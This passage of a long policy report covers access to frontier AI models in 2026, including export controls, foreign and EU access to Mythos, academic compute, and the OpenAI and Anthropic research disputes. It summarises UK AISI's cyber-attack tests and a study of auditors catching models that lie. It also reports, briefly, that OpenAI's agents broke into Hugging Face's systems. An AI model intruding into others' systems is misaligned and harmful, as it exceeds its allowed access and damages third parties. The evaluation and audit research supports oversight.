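The evidence since her June prediction is mixed. The appeals court's ruling supports it, because the court let the department exclude a supplier that refused a contract term. An order's effects can also spread beyond what it requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic had told Lin that the original measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss few companies would risk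 to avoid a 30-day test.

On the other hand, GSA's announcement of the OpenAI agreement mentions terms to protect government data but no duty to submit models for testing. The government also has less leverage when only one company has what it wants. The NSA, for example, used Mythos despite the government's own blacklisting.

### What the public can find out

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. In 2023 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that most of the inventories it checked were incomplete or inaccurate. Anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets.

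Companies publish success stories about government use of their AI. OpenAI reports that CDC staff now produce most first drafts of literature reviews in under 30 minutes, instead of days or months, and that Georgia's revenue department can digitise a tax form in 15 minutes instead of up to two weeks. These results may well be real, but OpenAI selected them for an announcement of its discount and gave no error rates.

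The public has learned much more from Anthropic's lawsuit. The government had to hand over internal messages, including a State Department instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Lin's ruling describes which agencies cut off Claude, what the Defense Department's terms allowed and how the negotiations went. Without the dispute, most of this would probably have stayed private.

Even a lawsuit reveals little about what intelligence and military staff ask a model to do. Claude Gov records risk scores for their prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but if someone in the department had used it that way, the evidence would be on government systems and the company might never find out.

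## Access for countries other than the United States

In 2026, the US government decided who could use new models and cut off a supplier it distrusted. Few other governments could do the same. The strongest models come from American companies, so other governments mostly had to ask those companies for access. Whether a country got access depended partly on how close its ties to the US government were, and partly on what it wanted the model for and how quickly it could agree on terms.

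### Britain as a tester

Britain had some of the best access of any foreign government, through UK AISI. Anthropic let the institute test Mythos Preview, and AISI published the results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

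The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Still, the tests gave British officials their own evidence about Mythos when most governments had only Anthropic's description.

The institute had access for more than one test. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute was testing Mythos 5 in late July 2026.

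This access depended on Anthropic's goodwill. In September the company released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times story cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

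One model is weak evidence for such a large trend, and at about the same time OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But the episode showed how weak the institute's position is. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that a tester relying on volunteers "has no teeth". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, leaving UK AISI out also makes the testing worse for Americans.

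### Allied organisations as users

Testing can show a government how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't fix anyone's software. For that, an organisation needed a place in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic opened to about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic didn't name them, but the Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that they came from countries including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* also lists India, Japan, South Korea and eight countries in continental Europe. Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix, SK Telecom and NATO reportedly joined.

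The new partners, like the first ones, could use Mythos only for defensive security work. A country on the list was not necessarily well protected, because only one or two organisations there may have had access. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need access to the most advanced security tools.

The White House influenced the programme's growth before it had formal power over it. In the spring it opposed, on security grounds, a plan to add roughly 70 organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission that the Commission would need American permission to get the model. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government before the June expansion, so officials had presumably dropped their objection by then.

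Since August 21, business customers outside Glasswing have been able to get their code scanned by Mythos 5 through Claude Security, without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the customer gets a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. This is a sensible way to widen access, because a stolen list of repairs is much less useful to a criminal than access to the model, but it requires the customer to show its code to an American company.

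### Europe's long wait

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, appeared in the June reports as a new Glasswing member, but it didn't get to use Mythos until September. Anthropic had told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on terms. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The EU also had to set up a framework for using the model securely, according to a source in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US export controls then interrupted the process.

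On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic first announced the Mythos line. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA could use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI was much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

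So the EU always had some access to an advanced security model. OpenAI had sent George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to offer the Commission its security model while Anthropic was still withholding its own, and it gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to several large European firms, including the Spanish bank BBVA, according to The Paypers. OpenAI may well have wanted to help, but it also had a chance to look more reliable than a competitor in a market of 27 countries.

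The wait for Mythos affected eurozone banks most, because their American competitors had it from the start. TNW reported that British financial institutions also got access in the spring. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned that if attackers obtained a comparable model, banks without one would be structurally behind, according to TNW's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*. Germany's central bank supported the Commission in pressing Anthropic for access.

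### China's request

At a closed meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises the New York Times report of the exchange. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any connection with the government.

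Anthropic had little choice but to refuse. Its terms already bar Chinese-controlled companies from using its ordinary models, and the request alone alarmed the White House National Security Council.

### When European rules were the main obstacle

Before 2026, when a model reached Europe late, the cause was usually European regulation. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

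The study tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Most of the trouble came from data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain and the EU have broadly similar laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how the laws applied to AI. Nine other cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready. The figure of 56 may be somewhat too high, because the study had to rely on public sources and a company would often rather blame a regulator than admit that its product was late.

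Few of these delays affected the best model of the day. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late, while the model ranked first on a capability index. European programmers could still build on the model from the first day. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the Act's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable.

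In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public model in either market. But Anthropic and OpenAI began giving their most sensitive models only to selected organisations. The study's percentages don't capture this restriction, because a model that isn't on public sale in America doesn't count as late in Europe. In June, US export controls cut off Europeans' access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the study concludes that American security policy may now be the greater barrier.

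That conclusion rests on one episode, but the two barriers differ in kind. A company whose product conflicts with data protection law can change the product or wait for guidance, while a customer that loses access because of its nationality can do nothing to comply.

### The June shutdown from abroad

Because of the June 12 letter, businesses in places like Paris and Seoul lost access to a model they had been able to use for three days. Fortune reported that older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Few foreign customers can therefore have lost much. For two weeks Americans couldn't use the model either, because Anthropic had shut off access for everyone.

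Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer than American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. On June 26 the US government let more than 100 American organisations return to it, including many of the country's largest companies, according to *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026). Four days later Anthropic was still discussing the foreign members' return with officials, although those members had passed the same checks as the Americans.

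A commentary published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticizes the letter for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat, so that it applied to a French engineer protecting a power grid but not to an American cybercriminal. The European Commission said that such measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior security experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the controls.

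In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel argues that the letter is part of a longer shift, in which the question of who may use these models has moved from open politics into national security. Scholars call this "securitisation". Once officials describe something as an existential threat, a small circle can make exceptional decisions about it without the usual debate. Her main example is the early government access in Executive Order 14409, which depends on a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but the rules for doing so are set out in published articles of the AI Act.

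Hurel is right about the secrecy, but "open politics" overstates how open the earlier decisions were. Anthropic chose its first partners in private and named only some of them, and no parliament had voted on who should get GPT-3. In June, a foreign company's access came to depend on a closed decision by the US government as well as one by the developer. Foreign companies can influence Anthropic more easily than the US government, because they are at least potential customers of Anthropic.

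Hurel also warns that developers now bargain with Washington separately, which makes it easier for officials to shape what each developer sells. She proposes shared, published standards for what a "trusted partner" is, what triggers a review and when access expires. The US government could adopt these without revealing its classified tests, but it would lose some freedom to improvise.

### Building a substitute

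Europe's most direct answer to Mythos was a security model from the French company Mistral, intended for banks that couldn't get the American model. BNP Paribas, the eurozone's largest bank, helped to develop it and was reportedly testing it, according to heise online's *European answer to Mythos*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told French legislators that relying on Anthropic was dangerous in itself. "You can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos," he said, as quoted in The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026).

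Mensch had a product to sell, and his description of the talk about Mythos as "fear-mongering" fits poorly with UK AISI's results. But his point about source code stands even if Mistral's model is weaker. A bank that lets a foreign company's model search its systems also creates a list of its own weaknesses, and it has to trust both the company and the company's government to keep that list safe. When the partnership became public, nobody outside the project had shown how the Mistral model compared with Mythos. A weaker scanner may still be worth having because it finds some flaws, but an attacker with a stronger model will look for the ones it misses.

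Governments are also paying for models and computing centres of their own. RUSI's commentary lists a planned "fully sovereign" British model involving BAE Systems and Thales UK, an EU package for technological sovereignty, and Latam-GPT, a Latin American model linked to the region's first supercomputing centre. These projects may be useful for local languages or confidential data even if their models are far less capable than the most advanced ones. GMF, an American foundation that works on relations with Europe, considers full technological sovereignty unachievable. It expects Europe to move its national security data to home-grown systems and leave most commercial users on American ones. France's domestic intelligence agency has already replaced the American data company Palantir with a French supplier.

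### Open weights and China's export list

Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own computers. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese developers could gain a great deal if other countries decide that American models are unreliable.

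People who download a model still depend on its developer for the next version. Most downloadable models come from American and Chinese laboratories and are distributed through GitHub and Hugging Face, which are American platforms, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out. CEPS also warns that the Chinese models have weaker safeguards. This matters less to a security team, which often wants fewer refusals, than to a ministry building a public chatbot.

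China may restrict its own exports too. On October 16, 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad. The draft does not cover use through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

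As written, China's draft is almost the reverse of the American letter in June, which cut off foreigners' use of models over the internet. The draft would leave that use alone and regulate the transfer of technology. A country that has already downloaded Qwen can keep it, but a country planning its public services around future Chinese models now has to consider that a licence might be delayed or never granted, even if the ministry means what it says about most technology staying free.

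### Bargaining for access

In July, a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would secure access to frontier models if the United States imposed further restrictions. The digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) replied that these models help with advanced research and cybersecurity but make up a small share of demand, and that capable models are already available for most uses. It planned to work with several providers and make the best use of the models it could get. This is probably the right plan for a small state, but it does little for security teams, who are among the few users the ministry agreed could benefit from frontier models.

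The EU can bargain harder, since the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to get ENISA access to Mythos. The Commission's powers became enforceable in August, and ENISA had the model in September. The timing suggests that pressure helped, but the Commission hasn't said so, and Anthropic had offered access before the powers took effect. The threat of a fine also works only on a company that wants to sell in Europe and is free to do so. If the US government forbids access that the EU demands, the developer has to break one government's rules or keep the model out of Europe.

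Allies have another source of leverage because American AI depends on them for hardware. GMF notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in making advanced chips. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become public. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also asked for an American-led coalition with common rules on access to advanced models. A treaty with guaranteed notice and a right of appeal would be more useful to an ally than another voluntary programme. But threatening to withhold chip-making equipment would hurt the allies' own exporters, and the Netherlands seems unlikely to do so over a model that became available again within three weeks.

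### Security and dependence

The American case for limits starts from a real danger. UK AISI showed that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network, and a later version cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an ordinary commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Each additional partner gives intruders another place to steal a login. Foreigners also benefit from a programme they can't join, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, users in Jakarta are protected too once they install the update.

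That benefit doesn't extend to software that only one country uses, such as its tax system, its banks' in-house programs or the products of its small software firms. In May, TNO, a Dutch research organisation, worried in *Mythos highlights the need for European cooperation on AI* (2026) that European software makers and users would have to defend their systems without the tools that big American companies had. A government without these tools can't easily judge its exposure, because it doesn't know what a stronger model would find in its code.

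The security case for withholding Mythos from China's or Russia's intelligence services is convincing, but it is much weaker for a vetted hospital supplier in Belgium. On June 22, the heads of the Five Eyes security agencies, including the American ones, wrote that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and that they "must act swiftly to remain ahead" (NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026)). At the time, American export controls still barred four of the five countries from Mythos 5.

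## Universities and independent researchers

Universities have even less to bargain with than most governments. They got computers and the internet early because public agencies paid for both. In 2019, academics were the first outsiders to work with the full GPT-2. But none of the launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing in April 2026 was a university.

A researcher may lack computing power, permission to use the strongest models, or deeper access to a model. Without enough computing power, a researcher can't train a large model from scratch, which rules out most experiments on how training data or design affects its behavior. Without permission to use the strongest models, a researcher can't measure their abilities or try them on a hard problem in biology or mathematics. Deeper access means seeing or changing more than an ordinary customer can, and may include the weights,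 a version with fewer safeguards, or records of how people use the model. Researchers need some of this access to find out why a model lies or how often people ask it for medical advice.

### Computing power

Companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The computing power behind these models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A university that doubled its computing power every year would still have fallen behind by a factor of more than four in three years.

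Many academics work with only a few chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and about two-thirds rated their satisfaction with computing resources at three or less out of five. The paper also found that four chips could reproduce the training of Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. That is enough for many experiments, but Pythia-1B has fewer parameters than GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

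A university group with exclusive use of eight Nvidia H100 chips could perform about 10²³ operations in a year, if training achieved 40% of each chip's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations. The group would need about a thousand years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and about a century for a run a tenth of that size.

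Public supercomputers come much closer. Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of similar speed, and Europe's JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. On the same assumptions, Isambard-AI could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, and JUPITER in four months. But nobody else could use either machine in the meantime, and developers also run many smaller experiments before a final training run.

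In January 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give researchers shared computers, data and software, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the pilot's computing, so American academics who want an alternative to the companies' computers still depend partly on those companies.

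Few academics want to build a rival to Claude, and small models are enough to test many ideas. The shortage of computing power does the most harm when results might depend on a model's size. A safety method that works on a model with a billion parameters may fail on a far larger one, and a university usually can't afford to test it at that scale.

### Free accounts and what they include

Most researchers only want to use a good model. On July 29, 2026, OpenAI offered free accounts through 2027 to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers, as part of more than $250 million for outside research. Applicants had to work at a degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. This requirement excluded independent researchers and staff at many small colleges. Universities that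 already had ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for whole campuses, could add the free accounts to it.

Within two weeks, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places. It had planned to start with 10,000, so it held a lottery. In November, according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI raised the eventual total to 200,000 and offered 50,000 new grants to whoever applied first. A lottery is fairer because it doesn't favour people who hear about the offer early.

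The new grants may also be worth less. Researchers in the first round got GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which was then OpenAI's strongest version for difficult work, and could invite four colleagues. The November grants provide ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary consumer subscription, for the recipient and up to two colleagues.

Neither round gave academics a model before other customers. OpenAI's programme offered a discount on GPT-5.6, which had been on general sale for almost three weeks when the programme opened. A free account also doesn't remove safeguards, so a microbiologist whose questions set off Fable's biology classifiers still has to apply to one of the life-science schemes that drug companies use.

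Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards also risk losing their accounts, because terms of service often forbid such testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from closing an account, and someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not count as a security researcher.

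### What outside evaluators need

Developers sometimes invite evaluators to test a model before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluators' access to the model, the information they receive about it, and the time they have. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave each word. "White-box" access gives access to all of the internal workings and lets the evaluator train the model further.

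Evaluators often have very little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hurried evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, or raise a false alarm because they can't repeat a test that gave a surprising result. Evaluators without early access have to wait for the commercial product, which has its safeguards on.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a model whose release depends on the result of the evaluation.

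Developers have some reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator who sees a model's word probabilities can work out details of its size and design, and one with a version that never refuses could use it to hack someone. Charnock and colleagues think precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and staff screening, would probably be enough. Evaluators can also run some tests on a model's internals through an online interface without getting a copy of the weights.

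In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how much difference deeper access makes. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and compared their results on three tasks, varying how far each auditor could see into the model under test, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor itself was.

In the fairness test, the auditor estimated how much a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was reasonably large. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is unsurprising because this kind of unfairness is visible in the model's answers.

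Deeper access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer, who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. Auditors that saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made, but results improved as auditors saw more of the model's internals.

The last test was whether an auditor could tell when a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored auditors from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect separation of lies from honest replies). Auditors with 3,000 examples but no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 examples and a view of one layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and a view of one layer, they scored 0.98. Seeing more layers barely improved the scores.

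A developer might be willing to show an auditor one layer even if it would never hand over the weights. But an auditor can't know in advance how a model will lie, and the lie detectors did worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Even with the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies, and extra data often made them worse.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

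After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was far more limited than any of these proposals. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, according to Goyal and colleagues.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model couldn't have caught that failure, because it began much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised in September.

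On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, none of them a university: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's unpublished tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. The staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce may tell the public which of its own requests OpenAI refused.

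Transluce can't publish its results on internal-only models. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. But the public will learn only about released models, which other researchers can already test to some extent.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and it too can publish the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said staff conversations show evaluators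 what they have missed.

OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Both points seem right. Six weeks with unpublished tests is a real improvement on less than a week with a finished model, but it still falls short of an employee's access, since employees can talk to colleagues without permission.

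### Mathematicians and OpenAI

Mathematicians need little equipment, so their quarrel with OpenAI is mostly about permission and credit. OpenAI estimates that its average October result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Failed attempts would add to that, but many mathematics departments could have afforded the total if OpenAI had let them use the model.

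The quarrel became public in September, after an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with another mathematician, Levent Alpöge. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), Buckmaster accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit a co-author from Anthropic on a solution. He also asked whether OpenAI had used his work in Codex to produce its own proof. He raised this only as a question, but other mathematicians began to wonder the same about their own work.

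Many winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, then signed a letter of protest. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026) put the number at 24, and Сизов put it at 25. The medalists wrote that AI companies often rushed to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas or citing earlier work. They also feared that AI-made ideas would never become part of mathematics unless people understood them and passed them on.

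OpenAI responded by consulting an independent group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Сизов (2026), in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*, the group's first request was that AI developers stop testing hard mathematical problems on their in-house models. A week after the group published its recommendations, OpenAI released its hundreds of October manuscripts.

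OpenAI followed some of the advice, such as publishing results quickly. But it gave summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 719 manuscripts it hadn't withdrawn, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only those ten. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it has to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. It also promised to pay for workshops on the results and said it was working to release the model.

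Stopping was a lot to ask, because it could have left important problems unsolved for longer. OpenAI's answer would be more persuasive if the company had also let mathematicians use the model, instead of leaving them to work out what the proofs meant.

On October 26 OpenAI tried another approach with three more results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to make sense of them. The experts recommended a different plan for each subject. OpenAI published its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space is needed to turn a needle, for any mathematician to study. It planned to assemble an outside group to interpret its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how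 hard some computing problems are. It kept the physics result private until another group of experts decided how to release it.

Many researchers were excited by the results but annoyed by how OpenAI released them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), which summarises interviews by The Verge. They wanted to get on with checking the work, and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who controlled the process. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) said the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

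OpenAI has a good defence for the Kakeya proof, since anyone can read it. The physics result is harder to defend because physicists outside the chosen group can't check it or build on it, yet knowing it exists may make them hesitate to spend years on the same problem.

### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Anthropic faced a similar dispute in biology. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did.

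Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

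Both accounts could be true. Anthropic's biologists may have pointed the agents towards a kind of enzyme that specialists already found promising without ever seeing the Copenhagen team's conversations. Outsiders would need to see the staff's instructions to the agents to judge how independent the agents were.

A scientist who discusses unpublished work with Claude or Codex now has to trust a company that may be looking for the same discovery. It helps if the company promises not to train on the conversation, but the scientist can't check whether it keeps that promise. A laboratory can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable.

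### Whether universities have lost their place

Universities are no longer reliably among the first users of new models, but far more academics can use a strong model now than when academics were most of the first users. In 2020, tens of thousands of researchers applied for a few places on GPT-3. By July 2026, OpenAI estimated that 1.3 million people used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study of more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who already use ChatGPT are probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

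Open-weight models also let academics look inside the model, retrain it and keep the same version for years, so that other laboratories can repeat their experiments. Even a paying customer of Anthropic doesn't get this access. Goyal, Cen and Ho, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, could study lie detection at every level of access because they had downloaded the models.

This is less useful for studying frontier models. The most capable models are also the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI, because developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. A lie detector that works on an open model with 70 billion parameters may not work on Mythos, and a university can't find out unless Anthropic gives it access.

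How much a late start matters depends on the subject. A historian who gets a better model two months late may lose very little, because the archive will still be there, but a mathematician may find that someone with earlier access has already solved the problem they were working on. OpenAI began training its new model on August 28, and by September 21 the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

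## Which businesses adopt first

Any company can buy access to a frontier model once it is on general release, but some can use it much more than others. A business has to pay for the model, get enough computing capacity from the developer, satisfy its own security staff and find people who can use the model well, all of which is easier for large firms.

### Price and capacity

Developers charge businesses mainly by the token, and prices have fallen quickly. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview did in April. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and 10% more to process requests only in the United States.

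Subscribers pay a fixed fee and can use the model up to a limit, which the developer can lower when it is short of computing power. In its March Economic Index report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) suggested that some subscribers choose a weaker model for simple tasks to avoid hitting their limit. A firm that pays by the token avoids these limits but can end up paying much more.

Agents, which work through a task in many steps, are especially expensive. Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* explains that each step resends the whole conversation so far. The cost of a long job therefore grows roughly with the square of its length. Caching reduces this cost by storing text the model has already read. Rereading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, instead of the usual $8.

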